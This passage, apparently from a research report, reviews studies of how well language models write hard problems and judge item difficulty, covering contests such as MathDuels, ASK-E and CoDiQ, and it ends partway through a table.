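| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% | 88.4% | 85.7% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | 77.4% | 71.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.1% | 98.7% | 69.5% | 3.2% |
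| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 90.0% | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| All 18 entrants | 77.4% | 90.0% | 77.4% | 28.2% |

Models solved 90.0% of their own valid puzzles, which shows directly that here too they wrote, on average, within their competence. Weak models stayed especially far within theirs. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 98.7% of its own puzzles but only 69.5% of other models', and the difference was much larger for GPT-4o.

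GPT-5.4 is the outlier, because opponents failed to solve its puzzles more often than not, and it failed 115 of its own 670, although it solved nearly everything the others wrote. Its choice of topic may be one reason. Almost half of its puzzles involve hashing, which scrambles an input into a code that is hard to reverse. An author can write such a puzzle backwards by choosing the input first and computing the code from it. Another of its puzzles hides a factoring problem in six lines of code. Multiplying two large numbers is much easier than recovering them from the product, so an author can know the answer to a puzzle that it could not solve from scratch.

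The 90.0% figure needs two qualifications. Each author apparently had one fresh attempt at each puzzle, so a failure doesn't prove that the puzzle was beyond its ability. The figure also leaves out every puzzle with a wrong sample solution. Some of these may be unsolvable, but others may be valid puzzles that were too hard for their authors. This matters most for entrants like GPT-4o, which had three quarters of its puzzles excluded for this reason.

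### Sound problems with wrong keys

MathDuels has clearer examples of models failing valid problems they wrote. One of DeepSeek V3.2's problems concerns the Volterra operator, which turns a function on the interval from 0 to 1 into its running total. The problem asks how large the running total can be, relative to the original function, when the function's total over the whole interval is zero. The running total must then start and end at zero, and the ratio is largest, at 1/π or about 0.32, when the running total is half a sine wave. DeepSeek's answer key gave 2/√(5π), about 0.50. Fifteen of the 17 models that the paper counts for this problem answered correctly, and the verifier replaced the key.

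A problem that 15 of 17 solvers get right has a difficulty of about 1,400 on the MathDuels scale. DeepSeek's solver rating is 1,826, so the Rasch formula gives it about a 92% chance of solving such a problem on a fresh attempt. By the same method, Kimi K2.5 has about a 94% chance of solving its own subset-counting problem, which 16 of 19 solvers got right. Both figures are rough, because a model can be weaker in one field than its overall rating suggests. But they make it more likely that the two models made mistakes while writing the problems than that the problems were too hard for them.

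Xu and colleagues give these two examples but don't say how many answer keys were replaced in total. The 2% of problems that the verifier excluded is therefore only a partial measure of how often the models setting the problems make mistakes, and the figures from other contests are much higher.

*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) had ten models write questions for one another in six subjects. The model writing a question was shown its opponent's results on earlier questions. It submitted each question with an answer and a way to check it, and the question was used only if all three judge models accepted it. In the quantitative subject, the judges rejected 23.3% of the questions. Although the writers could use the earlier results to target weaknesses, opponents answered 83.8% of the accepted questions correctly, so most were within their reach.

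Chen and colleagues read rejected questions from their main tournament and found calculations that contradicted the submitted answer and derivations that didn't support it. Sometimes the model that wrote the question identified a flaw while checking its work but left the question unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of other models' questions correctly, yet the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote. This rejection rate should be higher than the MathDuels figure because it covers wrong answers and badly posed questions, and one judge's objection is enough to reject a question. No experts audited the judges, and some rejections may be mistakes.

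Weak models have even more trouble. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, asked eight models to write and answer one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, with up to five tries per field. The other models could challenge both the question and the answer. Judge models ruled on the challenges, and people decided when the judges disagreed. The four strongest models always produced a sound question with an answer that survived, but GPT-3.5 did so in only 8 fields.

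GPT-3.5 evidently did not keep to questions that it could answer. Some of its failures were probably sound questions with wrong answers, and others were probably badly posed, but none stayed in the contest. The contest kept only questions that the model that wrote them had answered acceptably at least once, so the surviving set looks closer to that model's competence than the full set would.

### Whether better solvers write harder problems

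Models that rank higher as solvers generally also rank higher as authors. The table gives the rank correlation between the two roles in each contest, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The MathDuels figure is calculated from the published ratings.

| Contest | Entrants | Rank correlation | What the author's score rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDuels | 19 | 0.59 | Hard problems |
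| Marro and colleagues | 8 | 0.69 | Hard questions and spotting errors in answers |
| LivingArena | 10 | 0.76 | Defeating opponents without having questions rejected |
| The Token Games | 18 | 0.81 | Valid puzzles that defeat opponents |

The MathDuels score comes closest to measuring difficulty alone, and its correlation is the lowest. In the other contests, the model writing the problems also has to get its own answers right or find mistakes in other models' answers, skills a good solver already has. Part of the higher correlations therefore probably comes from accuracy rather than from skill at writing hard questions.

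Four models entered MathDuels twice, once with high reasoning effort and once with less. With high effort, all four were better at solving problems and wrote harder ones, but three of them improved much more at solving problems than at writing them.

| Model | Gain as solver | Gain as author |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 680 | 175 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 417 | 416 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 354 | 127 |
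| GPT-5.4 | 310 | 158 |

The gap between ability and difficulty therefore widened for three models and stayed the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If this holds more generally, stronger models will write harder problems, but these will be further below their own ability. Four pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the author ratings depend partly on the penalty for extreme difficulties.

### What the extra writing stages add

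Models in MathDuels wrote harder problems when the process pushed them to. Xu and colleagues tested this with the four strongest problem writers, all at high effort: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. In the simplest version, the model was given a field of mathematics and wrote a problem in one step. In the second, it wrote its own prompt first. In the third, it also reworked the problem into a harder variant. Each version produced 432 results.

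| Writing process | Solver errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 22 | 5.1% |
| Own prompt, then problem | 41 | 9.5% |
| Own prompt, problem, then harder variant | 108 | 25.0% |

The error rate nearly doubled with the first addition and rose more than two and a half times with the second. This is good evidence that asking a model for harder items can work. Xu and colleagues don't report how many problems were broken in each version, so some of the extra errors may come from bad problems. But the main contest also used the full process, and the verifier excluded only 2% of problems there, so broken problems are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Solvers still got 75% of the answers right, so they could still solve the typical reworked problem.

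(For the version in which authors could also run code, the paper lists 84 errors and a rate of 21.8%, but 84 out of 432 is 19.4%. With either rate, code made little difference to the authors, as noted earlier.)

Stronger wording alone may do much less than giving models a finished problem to rework, as MathDuels did. Chen and colleagues also ran their contest with a prompt that left out the current scores, the instructions to attack the opponent's weaknesses and the requirement to escalate. The share of questions that defeated an opponent barely changed, from 7.4% with the full instructions to 8.0% without them. Under both prompts, the models could see their opponents' earlier answers and the scoring rewarded hard questions, so they had reason to write difficult ones either way.

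Models writing puzzles in the Token Games could also see the results of earlier puzzles, and their puzzles became slightly harder during a duel. Henniger and Poesia measured this by giving the valid puzzles to three other solvers. The strongest solver's success rate fell by 0.33 percentage points per turn, and the weakest solver's by 0.81. In the duels, opponents solved 594 of the 918 puzzles from the first turn and 490 of the 918 from the last, a drop of 104. An increase in valid puzzles that the opponent failed to solve accounts for 57 of that drop, and an increase in puzzles with a wrong sample solution accounts for the other 47.

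## Whether models can aim at a requested difficulty

The contests asked authors for hard problems but didn't say how hard. Test builders often need something more specific, such as a question that a strong student will answer correctly and a weaker one won't. Requests like this also help show why models write easy items. If the requested level is far below the author's ability and the item is still too easy, a lack of ability can't be the whole explanation.

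### Writing a question for one of two solvers

The most direct test of this is ASK-E, in which Pratt and colleagues ask an author for a mathematics question that exactly one of two solvers will answer correctly. The author doesn't know which models the solvers are, but it has four rounds to find out what they can do. In each round, it writes a trial question and sees both solvers' answers and a short summary of how each solver reached its answer. It then writes the final question.

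Gemini 3.1 Pro supplies the answer key through the three-answer check described earlier. At most 1% of any author model's sessions failed that check. A question counts as too easy if both solvers match the key and too hard if neither does. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the author models, Pratt and colleagues regraded every session with Claude Opus 5. No author model's success rate changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

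In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions for a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion. Both solvers found the remainder when 2023^2023 is divided by 100 and the tenth term of a sequence. The third trial question was how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C never have an A directly followed by a B. Qwen gave the right answer, 2,584, and Ministral gave 1,393. Both then solved a problem about dice. For its final question, Gemini reused the string problem with four letters to choose from and strings of length six. Qwen again answered correctly (2,911) and Ministral again failed (2,397). Gemini succeeded by varying a question that Qwen had already solved and Ministral had not, which takes much less skill than predicting the difficulty of a new one.

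The full test used 20 solvers, 17 of them open models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and three from Google's Gemini Flash series. Each author had 1,900 sessions, ten with each of the 190 possible pairs of solvers.

| Author | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

Each rate has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the order within the middle pair and within the bottom pair could be due to chance.

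These rates look low, but even perfect aim would not reach 100%, because solvers are inconsistent. Suppose the two solvers have chances P₁ and P₂ of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent. Then

P(exactly one is right) = P₁(1 − P₂) + P₂(1 − P₁)

If two solvers are equally able, the chance that exactly one of them answers correctly can't exceed 50%. If they are 400 Elo points apart and the question's difficulty is halfway between them, the Rasch model gives them chances of 76% and 24%, so exactly one answers correctly about 64% of the time. At 800 points apart, this rises to about 83%. Many of the 190 pairs are close in ability, so the best possible score must be well below 100%.

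Questions pitched halfway between the two solvers' abilities would also turn out too easy as often as too hard. The direction of a model's misses is therefore better evidence of the difficulty it aims for than its success rate is.

### Too easy, with room to spare

When weaker models missed the requested difficulty, they mostly wrote questions that were too easy, and the share of such questions rose steadily as the success rate fell. Limited ability may explain part of this, since a model with 4 billion parameters could well be unable to write a question that separates two Gemini Flash models.

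Limited ability explains Gemini 3.1 Pro's results much less well. It did best when one solver was small and the other large, and worst when both were large. With two large solvers, its questions tended to be too easy, even though it was stronger than any of the large solvers. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the strongest solvers, rated more than 500 points below it in MathDuels when both used low effort, as they did here. Gemini 3.1 Pro should therefore have been able to solve many questions that one or both solvers couldn't, so limited ability can't be the whole reason its questions were too easy.

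In a version of the test without the trial rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 50 questions with no information about the solvers. Pratt and colleagues then gave every question to all 190 pairs. Both solvers were right in 81.7% of cases, and exactly one was right in 16.3%. These successes were mostly in pairs that included one of the weakest solvers. In the remaining 2%, the question was too hard or had no agreed answer. When the questions missed, they were almost always too easy. Some caution would be reasonable when the solvers' strength is unknown, but a guess near the middle of their range would have produced some questions that were too hard and some that were too easy.

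The trial rounds raised the success rate from 16.3% to 44.9%. Gemini could evidently write more suitable questions after seeing how the solvers performed, so misjudging difficulty caused much of its earlier trouble.

It also overshot when both solvers were small. Its questions seem to have moved towards the requested level, but not far enough in either direction. Pratt and colleagues tested whether questions moved at all by having each author model write for an easy target and a hard one. The easy target was the gap between two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4b, and the hard one was the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. A separate small model, Qwen3.5-2B, attempted both sets. When the author was a frontier model, it failed the hard-target questions much more often than the easy-target ones. With less capable authors, there was little or no difference. The best authors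 therefore didn't succeed by writing at one fixed level that happened to suit many pairs. However, because the solver had only 2 billion parameters, its results can't establish whether the harder questions were hard enough for the Gemini Flash models.

The models writing the problems also ran at different thinking settings. The Gemini models used low effort, DeepSeek used high effort, and the Qwen models had thinking turned off. In MathDuels, higher effort made Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems much harder, so with more effort its problems here might have fallen less far below the requested difficulty.

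### Better solving after training to write

Pratt and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to write questions in this setting. The solvers were 12 models no better at mathematics than Qwen3.5-4B, and its answer to each final question was the key. The reward was 1 for a question that exactly one solver got right, 0.2 for one that was too easy, and −0.2 for one that was too hard. The researchers found that rewarding too-easy questions more than too-hard ones helped, possibly because unclear questions tend to be counted as too hard.

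The success rate rose in all three training runs. The model also got slightly better at solving problems, though it never received a reward for solving one correctly. The table gives its accuracy on competition problems, averaged over eight attempts at each problem and over the three runs.

| Test | Problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
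| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.9% | 44.9% |

Over all 550 problems, the average gain was 1.1 percentage points, with a range of 0.7 to 1.4 across the three runs. Pratt and colleagues take this as support for their view that writing problems at a set level draws on the skills needed to solve them. The larger gain on AIME 2025 amounts to about one extra problem out of 30. All three runs are also compared with the same measurement of the untrained model, so if that measurement happened to be low, all three would appear to improve. The result suggests that the two skills are related, but it is weak evidence of how closely.

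### Easy, medium and hard questions in class

Teachers usually request difficulty with a word such as "easy" or "hard". *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions that two small commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrote from the lectures of two data science courses. Each set of six contained two easy, two medium and two hard questions. The models wrote 378 questions in total, and 54 students gave 7,888 answers to the 311 that the instructors used.

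The requested difficulty had almost no relation to how the students did (a rank correlation of 0.06 with the share of wrong answers). Harder labels came with longer questions, longer answer options and more numbers. They also closely matched the type of thinking, from recall up to analysis, that the model assigned to each question (a correlation of 0.90). But questions with longer options were slightly easier for students (a correlation of −0.18 between option length and difficulty).

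For about 70% of the questions, every student who answered was right. This limits how high any correlation could be, so the correlation of 0.06 probably understates the models' ability to rank questions by difficulty. It also shows that the models missed the requested level, because with labels this uninformative, most of the questions labeled hard must have been among those that everyone got right. The quizzes were short and covered material the students had just heard, which would make most questions easier than in an exam.

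The timing of a difficulty rating may matter. *From Model to Classroom*, a 2025 study of multiple-choice questions in Portuguese, found that a model's ratings matched people's perceptions better when it gave them after writing the question rather than along with it. The ratings also agreed more with experts than with students, and both groups found most of the questions fairly easy.

Models do better when told which features to change. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (2026) describes a system that writes reading items at eight levels, each with set features, such as vocabulary, sentence length and complexity of reasoning. Experts who compared items from different levels noticed many of the intended differences. But these were impressions, and impressions of difficulty can vary with length, as An and Wang's labels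 did.

*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* has stronger evidence because it measured how often solvers were right. The researchers had a model edit existing questions to fit their hypotheses about what makes a question hard. One hypothesis was that a problem is harder if the solver has to keep track of four or more kinds of thing, so the model added shirts to a problem about the total price of some shorts, pants and shoes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters then attempted both versions.

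| Question set | Change in accuracy after edits to make questions harder | Change in accuracy after edits to make questions easier |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | −15.3 points | +32.2 points |
| Logic puzzles | −23.9 points | +28.5 points |

Edits in both directions worked on average, so a model can control difficulty when it has a tested account of what makes questions hard. Edits to make questions easier were more reliable, changing accuracy in the intended direction for 92% of the mathematics questions and 85% of the logic puzzles, compared with 71% and 78% for edits to make them harder. The original questions were far below the level of current frontier models, so the experiment doesn't show that the same method would produce questions near the editing model's own limit.

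### Judging the difficulty of existing items

A model that can't tell how hard a question is will have trouble writing one at a given level. Researchers can test the ability to judge difficulty separately by giving models finished items and asking how hard they are.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues did this in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, the reading and writing study mentioned earlier. They used 1,443 multiple-choice items from a college admission test, each labeled easy, medium or hard, and held back 217 for the comparison. The table shows how four models labeled the 65 hard items in that group.

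| Model | Labeled easy | Labeled medium | Labeled hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 56.9% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.6% | 52.3% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5 | 56.9% | 43.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 38.5% | 4.6% |

GPT-5.4 labeled only 3 of the 65 hard items as hard and called 92% of the medium items easy. GPT-5 did worse with more reasoning. Wang, Jiao and colleagues measured its agreement with the true labels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it scored 0.41 with minimal reasoning effort but 0.22 with high effort.

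Most of this problem comes from where the models set the cutoff between easy and hard. GPT-5's rank correlation with the true labels fell only from 0.52 to 0.47 as effort rose, so it still put the items in roughly the same order. Telling it to answer as a weak student raised its agreement score from 0.14 to 0.43 on the 1,338 items without figures, while telling it to answer as a good student made no real difference. The weak-student instruction gave mixed results for other models, and a small language model trained on labeled items did better than any of the prompted ones.

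Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested more than 20 models on a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and both parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The average rank correlation between the models' ratings and the students' results was only 0.28. GPT-5 reached 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44. The strongest models rated most items within a narrow range near the easy end, and models agreed with one another more than with the students. (This isn't fully independent confirmation, because the two studies share several authors and apparently many of the same reading and writing items.)

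A Brazilian study found the same bias on a different exam. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that in that study, *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), ten models rated 1,031 items from a national school-leaving test and all ten systematically underestimated the difficulty.

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, gave Claude Opus 5 hundreds of items from two medical licensing exams along with their measured difficulty. Claude wrote a guide to what made the items hard, and 12 models then rated new items with and without the guide. With it, they used more of the difficulty scale and generally came closer to the right broad level, but they did not consistently rank the items by difficulty more accurately.

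Having models attempt the items seems to predict difficulty better than asking them to rate it. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models simulate students answering questions from a national mathematics assessment. The simulated results correlated with real ones at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Models weaker at mathematics gave better predictions than stronger ones, presumably because they made more of the errors that students make.

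### Why poor judgment doesn't fully explain easy questions

Wang, Jiao and colleagues warn that models that can't judge difficulty may be unable to write items at a requested level. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why the items come out too easy. A model that calls hard items easy has a very high standard for "hard". If it wrote to that standard, its hard items would be harder than requested.

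In ASK-E, authors overestimated difficulty instead. An author that writes a question for one of two solvers expects the other to fail, so when both succeed, the question was easier than the author expected. The results may differ partly because one kind of test concerns students and the other concerns models. A strong model may underestimate both how much students struggle and how capable other models are.

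Another possibility is that models make little use of their judgment while writing. An and Wang's results fit this, since the models associated the word "hard" with longer questions of a certain type. A more direct test is to have a model write hard problems and then rate their difficulty.

Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, tested this with GPT-4o and programming problems. They gave it 1,825 problems from the practice site LeetCode, which labels each one easy, medium or hard. They then chose 21 of the hard problems and had GPT-4o write 385 new hard ones based on their titles. They told it to keep the same kind of algorithm, set large inputs and tight limits, and sketch a solution. Finally, GPT-4o labeled the difficulty of its own problems. The LeetCode set also happened to contain 385 hard problems.

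| Problems | Labeled easy | Labeled medium | Labeled hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 hard problems from LeetCode | 321 | 43 | 21 |
| 385 "hard" problems by GPT-4o | 0 | 384 | 1 |

GPT-4o rated all but one of its own problems below the difficulty it had been asked for. This supports the idea that how it writes problems and how it rates them are only loosely connected. However, it rated the LeetCode problems lower still, so the result doesn't show that it rated its own problems easier than real hard ones. Nobody attempted the new problems, so their true difficulty is unknown.

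The comparison between the two sets is also uneven. Tabib and Deedar removed the numerical limits from the LeetCode problems before GPT-4o saw them, and these limits often determine whether a simple program is fast enough. GPT-4o's own problems had large inputs and tight limits by design. This difference alone could explain why GPT-4o rated its own problems harder. It also wrote about 18 new problems for each original title, so many of them were probably similar, which would make the labels more uniform.

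### Signs of difficulty inside the model

A model may have more information about a problem's difficulty than its stated rating reflects. As it reads a problem, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict the problem's difficulty from these numbers. If the probe works on new problems, the activations contain information about difficulty, whether or not the model's rating reflects it.

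*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) fitted probes for problem difficulty to 60 models. The difficulty ratings came from human results for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the programming site Codeforces, and from language models' results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The best probes reached a rank correlation with these ratings of 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a linear probe could sort mathematics problems by difficulty.

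Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty well but have trouble expressing it. They rely on earlier work for the second half of this claim and did not ask their own models to rate the same problems. Their probes reached a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.28 for the stated ratings in Li and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different items. The probes also learned from hundreds of problems with known difficulties, while the models in Li and colleagues' main test were given no examples. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probes' training rather than from knowledge that the models have but do not express.

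The AMC and GSM8K problems also differ in ways other than whose results set the difficulty. A follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), removed these other differences by predicting both difficulty for students and the model's own success rate on the same AMC problems.

| Model | Student difficulty, probe | Student difficulty, word counts | Own success rate, probe | Own success rate, word counts |
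|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The word-count columns come from a formula based only on which words a problem contains. It predicts student difficulty nearly as well as the probes do, so much of the probes' accuracy may come from a problem's topic and vocabulary. The activations add some information beyond this, but less than a correlation of 0.87 suggests by itself.

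The model's own success rate was harder to predict, especially when the model reasoned for longer. This may be partly because the researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five attempts per problem, and because a model that solves most problems leaves little variation to predict. But the result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that models' difficulty ratings were hardly better than chance at identifying the questions the models themselves would get wrong.

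A model trying to write problems near its own limit needs this information, but probes find less of it in stronger reasoners before they start working on a problem. The model could still get it by attempting its draft several times without looking at its earlier solution. Neither of Lugoloobi's studies had models write problems, so it remains unknown whether models use any of these internal signals when they choose what to ask.

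## What happens when a model is asked to make an item harder

A test builder can give a model an existing item and ask for a harder version, once or several times in a row, instead of naming a target level. This is called escalation. Xu and colleagues found that one round of escalation in MathDuels raised the solvers' error rate from 9.5% to 25.0%. Other attempts have gone worse. The model may add calculation or extra conditions instead of a harder idea, or produce an item that no longer makes sense. Researchers described these faults as early as 2024, when they asked leading models for difficult questions.

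### Difficult mathematics in 2024

In *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, Shah, Yu and colleagues (2024) wanted questions harder than those in MATH, a widely used benchmark of competition problems. They took a list of 114 skills that MATH problems require, randomly picked pairs from different areas, and asked GPT-4 and other models to write questions that needed both skills. Most of the early questions were too close to existing ones, contained errors or were tedious, and the models often added laborious calculation instead of making the questions harder.

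In one of GPT-4's questions, a sequence starts at 1, and each new term is twice the previous term plus the previous term's position. The solver must multiply the first five terms (1, 3, 8, 19 and 42), which takes only arithmetic. Another question asks when a container of water that gains a quarter of its contents every minute will first hold between one and two liters. The models wrote many such questions about exponential growth, possibly because standard tests contain so many. A third question puts a square plot with 8-meter sides into the corner of a quarter-circle garden with an 8-meter radius. The plot doesn't fit, because its far corner would be about 11.3 meters from the center.

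Shah and colleagues then had the model check each of its questions by trying to solve it while looking for reasons to reject it, judging it against seven criteria, and solving it four more times. A question failed if all four answers differed. In sample batches from four models, these checks removed 5,501 of 8,929 questions (62%). Human annotators examined 813 questions and kept 210, about a quarter, after repairing what they could. They judged the rest to be wrong or too easy.

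The annotators also changed the question or its solution in 130 of the 210 cases. GPT-4 Turbo solved 58% of the questions they left alone but only 30% of those they modified, so people probably supplied part of the difficulty. In one case, a model-written question was to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 15⁴ + 16⁴, which a solver can do by working out the number. An annotator changed this to the two smallest prime factors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷, which requires an insight but hardly any calculation. The number is too large to work out by hand, but because 17 is odd, it must be divisible by 23 + 17 = 40, so its two smallest prime factors are 2 and 5.

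The finished questions were hard even for the models that had written them. GPT-4 Turbo solved 48% of its own, Gemini 1.5 Pro 59% and Claude 3 Opus 41%. But the annotators had often picked questions that models got wrong, so these figures don't show how hard the models' questions usually are.

### Questions written to fit an answer

A model can also make an item too complicated without being asked to make it hard. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models an answer and had each write a one-sentence question with that as its only possible answer. The models also had to answer ordinary questions that had those same answers. The test used 3,443 question–answer pairs, about half with numerical answers and half with names or other facts.

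The models were slightly better at writing a question to fit a factual answer than at answering a factual question, but when the answer was a plain number, they were much worse at writing than at answering, by more than 80 percentage points for some models. The numerical comparison makes answering look especially easy because the questions the models had to answer were single calculations such as 26 × 4. But the models could have written single calculations too, and they often wrote something more elaborate.

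Given the answer 488, for example, GPT-4 asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers. When Balepur and colleagues gave it that question without the intended answer, it correctly replied 77. Given the answer "127 countries", Claude Opus asked how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council, and later correctly answered 188. Claude Opus correctly answered 33% of its own unsuitable questions, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain these errors.

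Balepur and colleagues call such questions invalid because they don't fit the given answer. In this report's terms, many of them are valid but wrongly keyed, so they would look very hard even though the models that wrote them can solve them.

The failed number questions often involved several steps, such as adding up the legs of a human, a cat and a spider. The successful ones usually needed a single operation or a familiar fact, such as the number of days in a leap year. Balepur and colleagues suspect that models learned this preference for complexity from human ratings, because people tend to favor complex answers even when those answers are wrong. They did not test this explanation.

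### Eight rounds of "make it more difficult"

In *CoDiQ*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model is repeatedly asked to make a question harder. They describe a "generator capacity ceiling", meaning that a model has trouble writing questions much harder than those it can reliably reason about. They assume this ceiling rather than demonstrate it, since they did not measure how well the models solved the questions they wrote. They also warn of "fake hard" questions, which look difficult but are unsolvable or poorly defined because the model added complexity in ways that broke the question's logic.

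The experiment started with 200 fairly simple problems, half in mathematics and half in programming. In each round, the author model rewrote the latest version to make it more difficult. Other models scored the new version's difficulty and checked whether it was solvable. The process ended after eight rounds, or sooner if a new version was easier than the last one or failed the solvability check. The author model didn't write answer keys, so the experiment can't measure how often making a problem harder leads to a wrong key.

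Peng and colleagues scored difficulty in two ways. First, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 model sorted questions into G groups from easiest to hardest, and a question in group j scored (j − 1)/(G − 1). The fourth of five groups, for example, scored 0.75. Second, a small neural network used Qwen3-8B's activations at the start of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer would be correct. Questions with a lower probability were scored as harder.

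They also compared two prompts. The simple one asked for a much more challenging, competition-level version. The more demanding one added six strategies, such as disguising a known theorem or reversing the problem, and required several non-trivial reasoning steps. The table shows the scores for the hardest version that passed the checks, with the simple prompt's score first.

| Author | Average rounds | Doubao's score | Network's score | Average score |
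|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 2.8 → 2.7 | 71.2 → 73.2 | 65.8 → 83.3 | 68.5 → 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.9 → 2.1 | 68.5 → 63.8 | 74.4 → 61.5 | 71.5 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.3 → 2.2 | 50.6 → 63.0 | 54.8 → 46.5 | 52.7 → 54.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.1 → 2.6 | 45.9 → 53.9 | 44.4 → 44.2 | 45.2 → 49.1 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 2.7 → 1.7 | 48.8 → 54.7 | 43.7 → 30.0 | 46.3 → 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.4 → 2.4 | 39.2 → 49.8 | 59.6 → 41.9 | 49.4 → 45.8 |
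| Qwen3-4B | 4.2 → 2.8 | 36.8 → 49.1 | 40.4 → 42.7 | 38.6 → 45.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3 → 1.4 | 25.6 → 32.3 | 37.1 → 37.3 | 31.4 → 34.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.4 → 1.0 | 17.2 → 22.4 | 35.0 → 29.2 | 26.1 → 25.8 |

The demanding prompt raised the average score of GLM-4.6, the largest model, by about 10 points, but lowered the averages of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Every model got through fewer rounds with it. Model size doesn't explain these score changes well, because Qwen3-4B gained about 7 points while the larger Qwen3-8B lost almost 4.

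Peng and colleagues also ran three of the models without the solvability check.

| Author | Doubao's score | Network's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.3 → 74.6 | 47.5 → 65.0 | 56.4 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.6 → 58.6 | 55.6 → 63.1 | 50.6 → 60.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 → 53.5 | 39.1 → 53.3 | 36.3 → 53.4 |

The scores are relative to the other questions in the same comparison, so they can't be compared between the two tables, but the direction of change within each table is informative. The demanding prompt raised Qwen3-8B's average from 36.3 to 53.4 without the check, but lowered it from 49.4 to 45.8 with the check. The simplest explanation is that much of the extra difficulty came from questions that the check would have rejected.

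### Difficulty as judged by models

The two scores often disagree, which makes the results with the check harder to interpret. The demanding prompt produced harder questions for eight of the nine question-writing models by Doubao's ratings, but for only three by the network's. Qwen3-8B's lower average comes entirely from the network's score, since Doubao rated its questions about 11 points harder. GPT-OSS-20B is the only model whose questions became easier by both measures.

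Neither score is a solve rate. Doubao's instructions list the number of steps and calculations as a sign of difficulty, so a tedious question can rank as difficult. The network was right only 72.5% of the time when predicting whether Qwen3-8B would answer a test question correctly.

This also weakens the claim that the questions in the finished CoDiQ dataset are harder than real competition problems. The dataset's questions scored 87.1, compared with 51.5 for problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The paper's abstract attributes this comparison to human evaluation, but the scores came from the same two automatic measures. The dataset's questions also average 1,073 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 128 for the 200 starting problems.

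In *SAND-Math*, Manem, Brahma and colleagues (2025) also relied on model ratings. They had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite mathematics problems using an advanced theorem and a concept from a randomly chosen field. After one rewrite, the average rating from a Llama model rose from 5.02 to 5.98 out of 10, although the prompt set a higher target, such as 8. Another model scored 49.2% on AIME 2025 when trained on the rewritten problems, compared with 46.4% when trained on the originals. This suggests the rewrites were more useful for training, but it doesn't show how much harder they were to solve.

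### How the rewrites fail

Peng and colleagues grouped the reasons for failed rewrites by type. The table combines their smaller categories of unsolvable questions.

| Reason | Failures | Share |
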